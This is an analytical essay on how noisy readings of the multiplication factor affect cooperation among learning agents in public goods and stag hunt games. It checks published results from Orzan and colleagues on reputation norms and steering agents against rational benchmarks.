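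Learning agents can come close to this standard. The workshop paper by Orzan and colleagues used four games, with f = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. These values are also symmetric around 2, so the cutoff is the same. Its uncertain agents had no communication and no explicit model of the noise, yet they ended within about 0.08 of the benchmark at both noise levels.

The stakes are small, however. An agent that always knew f would earn 0.75 coins more per round, on average, than one that always kept its coins. At σ = 2, the rational agent earns only 0.28 more. An agent that always contributed would earn the same on average as one that never did, because its profits in games with f above 2 would offset its losses in games with f below 2. Even at a reading of 3.5, contributing gains the agent about half a coin on average, in a game whose payoffs can reach 14. A learner must detect that small difference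 among rewards that vary much more for other reasons.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark assumes that the agent acts on one reading. An agent with a memory could do better in a 200-round encounter by averaging its readings, since each has an independent error. After 16 rounds, the average would be as accurate as a single reading with σ = 0.5. The agent could learn even faster from its payoffs, which depend on the true f. If it remembered both players' actions, one round in which either player contributed would reveal f exactly. A patient agent would then have reason to contribute once to learn f, because this costs at most 3 coins in the training range and could improve its choices in every later round. The trained agents have no such memory, so the single-reading benchmark is the fair comparison for them.

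It also assumes that the agent is selfish. An agent maximising the pair's total payoff would contribute whenever its estimate of f exceeded 1. At σ = 2 it would always contribute, because even the lowest possible reading, 0, leaves its estimate at about 1.5. If both agents did this, the pair would do better on average than if both followed the selfish rule, but worse at f = 0.5. At f = 1.5, a selfish agent should therefore cooperate at a rate of 0.40, while an agent with the same information that values the pair's total should always cooperate.

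### How the prior takes over when readings are poor

What an agent believes about f before it sees a reading is its prior. The training study's prior has a mean of exactly 2, which is also the number of players, and the neat results above depend on this. To see what happens otherwise, it helps to replace the uniform prior with a normal one with mean y and standard deviation τ. In that case the estimate has a simple form, which Yildiz gives in *Global Games*, a set of lecture slides on game theory:

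$$E[f\mid x] = y + \alpha\,(x-y), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

The weight α on the agent's reading is close to 1 when the reading is precise and close to 0 when it is poor, and the remaining weight goes to the prior mean. For a prior as spread out as the training range, τ is about 0.87, so the agent should give its reading a weight of 0.75 at σ = 0.5 but only 0.16 at σ = 2.

Requiring the estimate to exceed n gives a cutoff for the reading of n + (n − y)σ²/τ². If clipping at zero is ignored, the cooperation rate in a game with true factor f is then

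$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{f-n}{\sigma} - \frac{(n-y)\,\sigma}{\tau^2}\right)$$

As σ grows, (f − n)/σ shrinks towards zero, so the true game has less influence. Meanwhile, (n − y)σ/τ² grows without limit in magnitude unless y equals n. With heavy enough noise, a rational agent therefore keeps its coins in every game if the prior mean y is even slightly below n, and contributes in every game if y is slightly above n. The contribution rate settles at one half only if y equals n.

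Suppose τ is 0.87 and the prior mean for two players is 1.8. At f = 3.5, where contributing is the best action, the rational cooperation rate falls as the noise σ increases, from nearly 1 at σ = 0.5 to 0.59 at σ = 2, 0.15 at σ = 5 and below 0.01 at σ = 10. If the prior mean is 2.2 instead, noise leads a rational agent to contribute even at f = 0.5, where contributing is a mistake. The cooperation rate there is 0.41 at σ = 2 and approaches 1 as σ increases.

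The same thing happens with the training study's test games. Three of the four lie below 2, and their average is 1.625. At σ = 2, an agent that expected only these games, each equally often, should contribute only if its reading exceeded about 3.2. Its cooperation rates would be 0.09, 0.13, 0.20 and 0.56, well below the 0.23, 0.31, 0.40 and 0.77 that follow from the full range. At σ = 0.5 the cutoff would be about 2.4, and the rate at f = 3.5 would still be 0.99. The deep Q-networks trained on the full range, so they should be judged against the higher figures. At σ = 2, a cooperation rate of 0.56 at f = 3.5 would be too cautious for them, though it would be ideal for an agent trained only on the four test games.

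Group size has a similar effect, because a larger group raises the threshold without changing the prior. With three players and the same range of games, an agent needs an estimate above 3 to contribute, but the prior mean is still 2. At σ = 2, even a reading of 10 would leave its estimate just below 3. Rational agents would therefore almost never contribute, even at f = 3.5, where contributing would still benefit them.

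In their workshop paper, Orzan and colleagues avoided this imbalance by choosing games in which contributing and keeping have the same expected payoff when f is unknown. The average f is 2 in their two-player set and 3 in their three-player set. They conclude that an agent with no information should choose between the two actions with equal probability. But any way of choosing gives such an agent the same expected payoff, so a learner that drifted towards always contributing or always keeping would lose nothing.

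In the linear game, therefore, noise can make a rational agent more or less cooperative, depending on the true f and the mix of games the agent expects. An experiment in which uncertainty reduces cooperation doesn't show that uncertainty harms cooperation in general, unless the mix of games is ruled out as the cause.

### When the best action depends on the partner

An agent can ignore what its partner will do in the linear game, but not in a stag hunt. One example of a stag hunt is the public good with increasing returns, where the factor is 1 if one player contributes and 2 if both do. Both contributing and both keeping are equilibria, and an agent can't tell from the payoffs alone which one to expect.

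When a game has several equilibria, noise in what the players observe can determine which one rational players choose. Economists study this effect in global games, which van Damme and Carlsson introduced in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a known class of games, and each player observes the result with some error. The extended public goods game with noisy readings also fits this definition, but it has only one equilibrium even without noise, except when f = n.

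*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* by van Damme and Carlsson (1993) gives a small example. Two hunters each choose between hare and stag. Hare gives a payoff of x whatever the other hunter does. Stag gives 1 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. If both know that x lies between 0 and 1, the game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt hare and one in which both hunt stag. Suppose instead that x can also fall outside this range, that every value is equally likely beforehand, and that each hunter privately observes x with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1.

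- Hunters whose readings exceed 1 choose hare, because they expect it to pay more than a stag ever could.
- A hunter with a reading of 0.95 has to allow for a 36 per cent chance that the other's reading is above 1. Stag is then worth at most 0.64 on average, less than the hare. The same reasoning rules out stag at every reading above about 0.85.
- Both hunters can work this out. A hunter with a reading of 0.80 therefore has to expect hare from anyone whose reading is above 0.85, which makes stag a worse choice at 0.80 as well. Repeating the argument lowers the boundary to 0.75, 0.69, 0.64 and eventually to 0.5.
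- Below 0, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does. The same argument from this side raises the boundary from 0 to 0.15, then 0.25, and again to 0.5.

The two boundaries meet at 0.5 because each hunter thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. At the boundary, hunting stag therefore succeeds half the time. The only strategy that survives is to hunt stag if the reading is below 0.5 and hare if it is above.

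The cutoff stays at 0.5 however small the errors are. Two hunters may know almost exactly that x is 0.7, and each may know that the other knows it almost as well, yet both will choose hare and get 0.7 instead of 1. They do this because each can still imagine that the other imagines a reading high enough to make hare the obvious choice. Van Damme and Carlsson showed that in two-player games with two actions, players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise shrinks to zero. In a symmetric game like this one, that equilibrium has each player take the action that is best if the other is equally likely to choose either action.

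This offers a way around the long chain of reasoning. In *Global Games* (2000), Morris and Shin examine an investment game in which investing pays θ if both players invest and θ − 1 if only one does, while not investing pays 0. A player can estimate θ, treat the other's decision as a coin flip and choose the better action. This rule says to invest if the estimate exceeds 1/2, exactly as the full argument does. Both players would already gain from investing together at any θ above 0, so between 0 and 1/2 they miss a profitable investment. (The paper's first formula for the probability that a player invests has its sign reversed. The correct probability is 1 − Φ((1/2 − θ)/σ), which rises with θ.)

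Noise thus causes mistakes in the linear public goods game, where a fully informed agent knows what to do. In a stag hunt, even fully informed agents can't tell which equilibrium to play. A little private noise selects one, but it can be the one that is worse for everyone.

Larger groups do worse when success needs everybody. If a stag hunt succeeds only when all n hunters take part, the cutoff is 1/n, according to van Damme and Carlsson's result for n players. Ten hunters will therefore chase hares as soon as a hare is worth more than a tenth of a share of the stag. A hunter at the cutoff thinks its reading is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it sees only a one in ten chance that all the others have lower readings and will hunt the stag.

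How far these results extend depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, proves that a single outcome still survives as the noise vanishes in games with more players and actions, provided each player gains more from a higher action when others choose higher ones. Which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the noise. For a single outcome to be guaranteed, the hunters must also be uncertain about something they share. Van Damme and Carlsson consider a case in which each hunter independently has a small chance of meeting an especially tempting hare, and both equilibria can then survive. If that chance is 5 per cent, two hunters can still cooperate when an ordinary hare is worth as much as 0.95.

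Yildiz shows that the argument leaves a single outcome only if private readings are precise enough relative to the prior. Even then, the prior can determine which outcome that is, if both the noise and the prior's spread shrink in a certain proportion. In one such case of the investment game, a player should invest only if its estimate of θ exceeds about 0.78 when its prior mean is 0, or about 0.22 when its prior mean is 1. Here the player uses the prior both to estimate θ and to predict what the other player is likely to expect, and therefore what the other is likely to do.

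Reputation introduces the same dependence into the linear game, because giving up coins for a good label is worthwhile only if later partners reward it. So a reading below 2 is no longer enough reason for an agent to keep its coins.

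## What happened when learning agents were trained under this uncertainty?

When agents have no reputations, the rational benchmark applies unchanged, so an agent in the two-player games should contribute if its reading exceeds 2.

Orzan and her co-authors have trained agents without reputations in three studies, but their summaries differ on how noise affects cooperation. In the 2024 training study, Orzan and colleagues conclude that uncertainty substantially lowers agents' ability to cooperate when cooperating would be best. In lecture slides on the other two studies, Grossi and colleagues conclude that uncertainty appears to have a positive effect on cooperation. Much of this difference comes from how the agents behaved before the researchers added noise.

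### Ten agents and a range of games

The training study used a pool of ten agents with four coins each. At the start of each epoch, the program drew two agents at random and a value of f uniformly between 0.5 and 3.5. The pair then played 200 rounds at that f. In every round, each agent received a new reading of f and then contributed or kept its coins. The readings were exact in one condition and had noise of σ = 2 in the other. After the last round, both agents updated their networks from those rounds and discarded the record. Training lasted 10,000 epochs, so each agent took part in about 2,000 encounters, or 400,000 rounds.

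The agents were very small deep Q-networks, with a single hidden layer of four units. They used a discount factor of 0.99, and explored 10 per cent of the time at first and 0.1 per cent by the end.

Orzan and colleagues measured cooperation in four test games, at f = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3.5. In these tests the agents always took the action with the higher estimated value, without exploring. The figures below are averages over the last 50 epochs of 20 independent runs, shown next to the benchmark for the same noise.

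| True f | Exact readings | Noisy readings (σ = 2) | Rational agent (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

### The odd result without noise

The most surprising result in the table is the cooperation rate of 0.78 at f = 1.5, where the agents had exact readings. Contributing there costs an agent one coin whatever its partner does, and the agents had no reputation to protect and no way to reward or punish a partner, so a self-interested agent should never contribute. Since the test policy had no randomness and every reading was 1.5, each agent must have contributed in every round or in none. In roughly four out of five cases, then, the agent's network had ranked contributing above the better action.

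Simpler learners did not make this mistake. Orzan and colleagues also trained ordinary Q-learners, which keep a table of values, on the four test games. Without noise, these agents learned to contribute at f = 3.5 and to keep their coins in the other three games, as the theory predicts.

The researchers offer two explanations for the deep networks' mistake. The first is that deep Q-learning does not guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium. That is true, but it explains only why a mistake was possible, not why the mistake favoured cooperation.

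Their second explanation is that the training range was unbalanced. The cooperative games, from 2 to 3.5, covered three times as much of it as the competitive games, from 0.5 to 1, so what agents learned in the cooperative games may have spread to the mixed-motive games in between. This can happen in a network but not in a table. However, the range is unbalanced only in how the researchers labeled the games. Keeping is the better action from 0.5 to 2, an interval as wide as the one from 2 to 3.5, where contributing is better. The stakes also match, since contributing loses an agent 3 coins at 0.5 and gains it 3 at 3.5.

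The payoffs are not balanced in size, though. They range from 1 to 5 coins at f = 0.5 and from 4 to 14 at f = 3.5. Deep Q-networks usually learn by reducing squared errors, so games with large payoffs can have more influence on the weights. A version of the second explanation may therefore hold, but for a different reason than the researchers give.

The discount factor also makes the task harder. With a factor of 0.99, later rewards can add up to about 100 times the payoff of one round. If both agents keep their coins at f = 1.5, the fully learned values are 400 for keeping and 399 for contributing. The same four hidden units also have to represent values of up to 1,400 at f = 3.5, so a tiny error in the fit can reverse the ranking of keeping and contributing.

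Too little exploration is another possible cause. Geng and colleagues found that it can make learners appear to cooperate at this game's benefit-to-cost ratio. However, the table-based learners explored only 1 per cent of the time and still learned to defect. No experiment in the training study distinguishes between these possible causes.

The mistake benefited the agents as a group. At f = 1.5 and a cooperation rate of 0.78, each earned an average of 5.6 coins per round, rather than the 4 they would have earned if all had kept their coins.

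### What the noise did

Noise reduced cooperation from 0.78 to 0.16 at f = 1.5 and from 0.98 to 0.40 at f = 3.5. Cooperation rose slightly at f = 0.5, to 0.09, and at f = 1, to 0.12. Orzan and colleagues describe behaviour in those two games as unchanged because they count a difference as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0001. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if noise had no effect. The p-values were 0.0021 at f = 0.5 and 0.0003 at f = 1, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a real increase.

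Some movement in both directions is rational, but the trained agents contributed too rarely overall. Averaged over the four test games, noise raises the rational contribution rate to 0.43, but the agents' rate fell from 0.45 to 0.19.

The gap is far too large to be chance. At f = 3.5, the average rate over 20 runs is 0.37 below the benchmark. The rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the average is accurate to within a few hundredths.

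One measure of this caution is the cutoff that would produce the observed cooperation rates. If all agents contributed whenever their reading exceeded some number t, the cooperation rate would be Φ((f − t)/σ). Solving for t gives about 3.2 at f = 0.5, 3.35 at f = 1, 3.5 at f = 1.5 and 4.0 at f = 3.5. The rational cutoff is 2 in all four cases.

These four numbers should be equal if all the agents shared one cutoff. They rise with f, which suggests that the agents differed or did not respond sharply to their readings. For instance, if 55 per cent of agents used a cutoff of 2.5 and the rest never contributed, the average rates would be 0.09, 0.12, 0.17 and 0.38, very close to the published ones. The averages therefore can't show whether every agent became too cautious or whether nearly half stopped contributing while the others behaved almost rationally.

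Excessive caution barely reduces an agent's own earnings. Over the full range of games, an agent with a cutoff of 3.5 earns only about 0.06 coins less per round than one with a cutoff of 2, because it also avoids many losing contributions. Its caution mostly harms its partners. At f = 3.5, the trained agents earned an average of 8.0 coins per round, whereas two rational agents with the same noisy readings would have earned 11.7. Of the missing 3.7 coins, an agent lost 1.1 through its own caution and 2.6 through its partner's. An independent learner adjusts only to the loss from its own caution, so it has little incentive to become less cautious.

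### An earlier experiment that came close to the benchmark

In the 2023 workshop paper, Orzan and colleagues trained pairs of REINFORCE agents on single rounds, each with f equal to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. In the condition most like the training study, one agent had exact readings and the other had readings with σ = 2. The best action in the linear game does not depend on the partner, so the uncertain agent's benchmark is the same as before. The table gives the rates for agents that could not communicate.

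| True f | Both agents certain | Uncertain agent (σ = 2) | Rational agent (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The uncertain agent's rates were all within 0.06 of the benchmark. When both agents were uncertain but the noise was only σ = 0.5, they cooperated at rates of 0.00, 0.20, 0.76 and 0.97, compared with rational rates of 0.00, 0.16, 0.84 and 1.00.

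At σ = 2, the published cooperation rates for f = 0.5 and f = 3.5 differ by 0.63, slightly more than the noise should allow. The two games produce such similar readings at this noise level that, however an agent uses a single reading, its cooperation rates can differ by at most 0.55 on average. Sampling error over the 80 runs may explain the discrepancy, or the noise may have been weaker than the paper's description implies. Treating the 2 as a variance would remove the discrepancy here, but would make the low-noise results slightly better than the noise should allow. The agreement with the benchmark is therefore good evidence that REINFORCE agents can learn roughly the right response to noise, but it doesn't precisely measure how well they do it.

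Some uncertain agents also had a Gaussian mixture model, which groups past readings into clusters and estimates the probability that a new reading belongs to each one. These probabilities were part of the network's input. Orzan and colleagues write that modelling the uncertainty did not change the outcome for the single uncertain agent, but their table shows an increase in every game, to rates of 0.36, 0.54, 0.68 and 0.84. These are 0.07 to 0.14 above the benchmark, so agents with the extra model were too willing to contribute, the reverse of the error in the training study.

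### The baseline decides the direction

At f = 1.5, noise raised cooperation from 0.02 to 0.36 in the workshop experiment and lowered it from 0.78 to 0.16 in the training study. The changes went in opposite directions because cooperation without noise was near zero in the first population and high in the second. With noise, both rates were above zero and below the rational 0.40.

The cooperation rate of 0.78 in the training study came from agents that had not learned to keep their coins when they knew f exactly. The table-based learners in the same paper did learn this. If the other agents had too, their rate of 0.16 under noise would have been a rise from zero. So the fall at f = 1.5 is weak evidence that doubt about incentives destroys cooperation in mixed-motive games. It shows that noise removed cooperation that the agents had no selfish reason for.

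At f = 3.5, the baseline cooperation rates in the two studies were nearly the same, at 0.98 and 1.00. Noise lowered cooperation in both, to 0.80 in one and 0.40 in the other. The first drop is about what rational doubt would produce, but most of the second needs another explanation. This is the more troubling result, because contributing at f = 3.5 is best for both the agent and its partner.

### Larger groups

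The multi-objective study is mainly about agents with different attitudes to risk, but its risk-neutral baseline provides a third comparison. In this baseline, an agent values a coin from the pot as much as a coin it has kept. Orzan and colleagues drew groups of four from a pool of 20 deep Q-learners. Each group played ten rounds with f between 0.5 and 6.5, and training lasted 20,000 epochs. With four players, contributing increases an individual's own payoff only if f exceeds 4.

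Without noise, the risk-neutral agents learned to contribute when f was above 4 and to keep their coins when it was below 1. Between these values they contributed some of the time, more often in games closer to the cooperative range. Adding noise of σ = 2 raised cooperation in the competitive and mixed-motive games. Orzan and colleagues write that the same effect had already been observed in the training study. Cooperation did rise a little in that study's competitive games, but it fell sharply in the mixed-motive game with f = 1.5.

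The paper plots cooperation rates as curves without giving the numbers, so only the direction of the changes can be compared with the benchmark. A rational agent here contributes when its reading of f is above about 4.4, because the average f of 3.5 slightly favours keeping. Under noise, its cooperation rates are 0.03 at f = 0.5, 0.07 at f = 1.5, 0.32 at f = 3.5 and 0.85 at f = 6.5. The first three rates would be zero without noise, so noise should increase cooperation at those values, as it did among the learning agents. At f = 6.5, a rational agent with one noisy reading should contribute less often than one that knows f, but Grossi and colleagues describe the risk-neutral agents as cooperating more in every case.

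Each of these agents saw its own reading and, unlike the agents in the training study, what its three opponents had done in the previous round. If all three contributed, they had probably received high readings, so an agent could use their moves to improve its estimate of f and do better than the single-reading benchmark. It could also respond to those moves by returning or withholding contributions. Either use may partly explain the rise in cooperation, so this is not a clean replication of the two-player result.

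The workshop paper's own experiments with groups of three are easier to check. Orzan and colleagues used six games, with f from 0.5 to 5.5 and a rational cutoff of 3. The table shows groups in which all three agents had readings with σ = 1 and could not communicate.

| True f | Exact readings | Noisy readings | Noisy readings and mixture model | Rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
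| 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 5.5 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Without the mixture model, the agents responded too weakly to their readings. They contributed too often in the worst game and far too rarely in the best ones. With the model, they came within about 0.06 of the benchmark in every game. The readings were equally noisy in both cases, so the agents without the model had the information they needed but failed to learn how to use it.

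Stronger evidence comes from a group in which two agents had readings with σ = 2 and the third knew f exactly. The third agent's best action depended only on f, and agents in a group without noise had learned it almost perfectly. With uncertain partners, however, the third agent contributed 11 per cent of the time at f = 0.5 and only 67 per cent at f = 5.5. Its partners' erratic behaviour made its rewards more variable, which may have hidden the advantage of the right action, although the paper does not test this. Noise can thus lower cooperation both by depriving agents of information and by making it harder for them to learn from the information they have. The benchmark accounts only for the loss of information.

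### Why the 2024 agents may have been so cautious

A difference in how rewards were scaled could also shift the benchmark itself. In the workshop experiments, Orzan and colleagues divided each reward by the largest reward available in that game. When an agent knows f, this doesn't change its best action, because both payoffs are divided by the same number. But scaling matters when the agent has to weigh several possible games against each other. Contributing loses 3 coins at f = 0.5, where the largest reward is 5, and gains 3 coins at f = 3.5, where the largest is 14. After scaling, the loss is 0.6 and the gain is 0.21, so the loss counts almost three times as much.

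For the two-player workshop games at σ = 2, this moves the rational cutoff from 2 to about 3.4. The corresponding rates are 0.07, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.52, well below the uncertain agent's 0.17, 0.36, 0.61 and 0.80. The workshop paper's agents therefore behaved as if their rewards were unscaled, even though the paper describes scaling them.

The training study presents the opposite puzzle. Orzan and colleagues describe the reward as equal to the game's payoff and mention no scaling. If they had scaled it as before, the cutoff over the continuous range would again be about 3.4, and rational agents would cooperate at rates of 0.07, 0.12 and 0.17 in the three lower games and 0.52 in the highest. The observed rates in the three lower games were close to these, at 0.09, 0.12 and 0.16.

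A good fit is poor evidence here, because the benchmark for an agent that expected only the four test games fits about as well, even though the deep networks trained on the whole range. Neither assumption fully explains the trained agents' caution, since they contributed only 40 per cent of the time at f = 3.5. Nor does either explain the 0.78 in the runs without noise, where a rational agent would keep its coins under both assumptions.

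The learning procedures also differed. Each update in the workshop experiments used a batch of games with separately drawn values of f. In the training study, each update used 200 rounds at a single f, and the agent then discarded the data. With exact readings, such a batch covers only one point of the network's input. With σ = 2, a batch from a game at f = 0.5 contains readings from 0 up to 4 or more, so it lowers the estimated value of contributing at nearly all the readings the agent will see. The next batch may raise it again. A small network that learns from one game at a time could easily end up with a poor compromise, but Orzan and colleagues did not compare different kinds of batches.

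The two experiments also used different algorithms, networks, discounting and sets of games, and the partner was certain in one and uncertain in the other. Any of these differences may have contributed to the gap at f = 3.5. The published results show that the 2024 agents were more cautious than their readings justified and that other learners facing the same amount of noise were not, but they do not identify the cause.

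### Are 200 rounds really a sparse encounter?

In the training study, the true f stays the same for a whole encounter while the noise changes every round, so an agent with a memory could soon find out which game it was in. Even if it lost 3 coins on a contribution that revealed f, it could use that knowledge to earn, on average, over 90 coins more in the remaining rounds than a rational agent that relied on one reading at a time.

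The trained agents had no such memory. Their rewards affected the network's weights, but only after the encounter, and the program usually drew a different f for the next one. Much of the uncertainty in this experiment therefore comes from how the agents were built. Two delivery firms with a shared traffic map, by contrast, would see their returns every day and soon know roughly what the map was worth. The results apply more naturally where returns arrive long after the decision, where an agent can't separate them from other income, or where each decision belongs to a new game.

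Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, so over 10,000 epochs each pair met about 220 times and played about 44,000 rounds together. That is a lot of contact for agents that are supposed to be near-strangers. Their interaction was sparse only in the sense that neither agent could draw on that history.

For agents like these, 200 rounds with one partner are equivalent to 200 separate one-shot games with the same f. Drawing a new partner and a new f for every round would not change the best decision rule or the benchmark. But it would mix different games in each batch of training data, which could change what the networks learn.

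Adding memory would change the problem much more, because an agent that remembers its partner's moves can reciprocate as well as learn f. At f = 1.5, reciprocity can work if there is only a one-in-three chance of another round with the same partner, and in the training study another round follows in 199 cases out of 200. The experiment is therefore evidence about agents that can neither investigate their game nor respond to their partner, but it is little guide to how agents that can do both would cope with the same noise.

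## Do reputation systems still work when agents misread the game?

An agent without memory can still act on its partner's public reputation. In the next part of their training study, Orzan and colleagues gave each of the ten agents a good or bad reputation and let every agent see its partner's reputation along with its own reading of f. They assigned reputations by stern judging, a norm under which agents earn a good reputation by contributing to good partners and withholding their coins from bad ones.

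### A judge that knows the true game

The program that assigns the labels modifies the stern judging norm by applying it only if the true f is at least 1. Below 1, it leaves every label unchanged, because nobody should lose a good reputation for refusing to contribute when contributions destroy value. It also makes a random mistake once in a thousand judgements.

This puts the boundary at f = 1, where contributing starts to benefit the pair, rather than at f = 2, where it starts to benefit the contributor. At f = 1, the norm still requires contributions to good partners, although these only move coins from one player to the other. Above f = 2, it requires agents to withhold coins from bad partners, although contributing would earn both players more. If two agents at f = 3.5 sensibly ignore the norm and always contribute, each ends the round with the label its partner had at the start. The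 agents then carry these labels into other games, where they may matter.

The judge also uses the true value of f, which the agents don't know. An agent that reads 0.8 when f is really 1.5 has good reason to keep its coins, but it gets a bad label for doing so if its partner has a good one.

### Labels with exact readings

Without noise, reputation worked well. The table-based Q-learners, which had kept their coins at f = 1.5, now learned to contribute at that value and continued to do so without any steering agents. They still kept their coins at f = 0.5 and contributed only rarely at f = 1. Labels raised the deep Q-networks' cooperation at f = 1.5 above the 0.78 they had reached without labels, but changed little at other values of f. Adding steering agents made no significant difference to the table-based learners.

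Anastassacos and colleagues, by contrast, found that learners failed under the same norm. Orzan and colleagues say the results differ because their game has a smaller gap between the payoffs for mutual contribution and mutual keeping. But a smaller gap gives agents less to gain from cooperating, and the benefit-to-cost ratio at f = 1.5 is three, while the earlier learners failed even at five.

How partners are matched is a more likely cause. Anastassacos and colleagues re-paired their agents every round, while Orzan and colleagues kept each pair together for 200 rounds and updated both agents' labels after every round. In Orzan's setup, from the second round on, a partner's label depends on how it has just treated this agent, so the label acts as a one-bit memory of their encounter. An agent that keeps its coins from a good partner is labelled bad, and may lose that partner's contribution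 in the next round. Much of what looks like reputation among strangers may therefore be ordinary reciprocity between two agents that keep meeting.

It is still odd that the agents could learn this, because each sees its partner's label but not its own. As with randomly matched partners, the Q-learning update therefore doesn't credit either action with its effect on the agent's reputation, so keeping should still look one coin better than contributing at f = 1.5.

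A possible explanation is that the agents rarely explored. An agent that nearly always contributes has little recent experience of keeping, so its estimate for keeping may date from a time when its partner was punishing it. Geng and colleagues showed that such outdated estimates can sustain cooperation among Q-learners even without reputations. Labels would make cooperation easier to sustain this way, because a discriminating partner ensures that agents learn a low estimate for keeping. Nobody has tested this explanation in the extended game.

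### Labels with noisy readings

With noise of σ = 2, labels raised cooperation in all four test games. The last column shows the rational benchmark for agents with no reputation to protect.

| True f | No labels | Labels | Rational agent without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Average earnings rose from 8.0 to 10.5 coins per round at f = 3.5 but fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.6, at f = 0.5.

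Even with labels, all four rates are at or below the benchmark for agents without labels. Labels may therefore have corrected some of the agents' excessive caution without giving them any reason to care about their reputation. The extra input could, for example, have changed how the small networks learned. A control run with meaningless labels would show whether the norm mattered. Anastassacos and colleagues included such a control, a norm that labels everyone bad, but Orzan and colleagues report none.

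The paper is inconsistent about the effect at f = 1. Its results section reports a significant rise in cooperation in every game except f = 0.5, but its conclusion says that reputation had no significant effect at either f = 0.5 or f = 1. Orzan and colleagues again require a p-value below 0.0001. Repeating their test (Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread) on the published averages for 20 runs supports the results section on f = 1, where the p-value is far below the threshold. But the p-value at f = 0.5 is also below it, at about 0.000003. This recalculation isn't conclusive, because it also gives smaller p-values than the published ones for the effect of noise. Still, cooperation more than doubled at f = 0.5, and it would be wrong to treat that as no effect because of an unusually strict threshold.

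### Why a good norm can lead to waste

This norm should produce some waste at f = 0.5 among rational agents. Suppose an agent meets a good partner that always contributes to good agents and never to bad ones. If f is at least 1 and the agent keeps its coins, it loses its good label for a round, and with it a contribution worth 2f.

Even when the agent gets the lowest possible reading, 0, it estimates f at about 1.5, so it expects contributing to cost about 1 coin now. Keeping would cost about 2.5 coins in the next round, on average, allowing for the chance that f is below 1, in which case keeping would not damage its label. Contributing is better as long as the label has at least a 40 per cent chance of deciding what the partner does.

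In a population where agents' behavior depends on labels, the best policy is to ignore the reading and act on the label alone. Cooperation would be nearly complete at f = 1.5 and f = 3.5. But agents would contribute just as readily at f = 0.5 whenever their partner had a good label, wasting coins they would keep if their readings were exact. The judge knows the true game and doesn't judge them at f = 0.5, but the agents can't tell that their reputation is not at stake.

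### More steering agents, more cooperation everywhere

Orzan and colleagues then replaced some learners with steering agents, which contribute if their partner is good and their own reading is at least 1. The steering agents' readings were as noisy as the learners'.

| True f | 0% steering | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
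| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 3.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The researchers write that cooperation increases in all environments, but at f = 3.5 it first drops, from 0.65 to 0.55. The drop doesn't meet their significance threshold, though it is about three times its standard error. The steering agents might cause such a drop by refusing to contribute to bad partners in a game where contributing benefits the contributor.

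They also call the rise in cooperation at f = 0.5 a slight improvement, but cooperation doubles from 0.22 to 0.45, and average earnings fall to 3.1 coins per round, below the 4 that agents would earn by keeping everything. In this game, the more of the remedy agents receive, the worse off they are.

The paper attributes the rise to readings having a lower limit of 0 but no upper limit, so that agents see more readings above 1 than below. This is wrong for f = 0.5, where 60 per cent of readings fall below 1 whether or not negative readings are set to 0. The steering rule is a better explanation, because it makes agents contribute at any reading above 1, while a selfish agent would contribute only at readings above 2.

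### Cooperation rates that the stated rule cannot produce

The cooperation figures for 90 per cent steering agents are too high. At f = 1.5, a steering agent reads f as at least 1 only 60 per cent of the time, so it can contribute at most 60 per cent of the time. Orzan and colleagues measure cooperation among the two agents drawn to play and don't mention excluding steering agents. If steering agents are included, average cooperation with nine of them and one learner could be at most 0.64, even if every label were good and the learner always contributed.

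Steering agents would fall short of their ceiling because they would damage each other's reputations. Whenever one misreads f as below 1 and withholds its coins from a good partner, the judge, who knows the true f, gives it a bad label. If p is the chance of reading f as at least 1, two steering agents playing together would have good labels only 1/(2 − p) of the time and would contribute in p/(2 − p) of their decisions. At f = 1.5, they would have bad labels 29 per cent of the time.

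| True f | Two steering agents, as described | Highest possible average, 90% steering | Published, 90% steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at most 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Counting only the learner's choices doesn't explain the published cooperation rates either. To reach 0.98 at f = 1, the learner would have to contribute to almost everyone, including the many steering agents that had lost their good labels by misreading the game. It would then contribute almost as often at f = 0.5, because readings in the two games are so similar that responding to them can change an agent's cooperation rate by at most 0.10. The published rates differ by 0.53.

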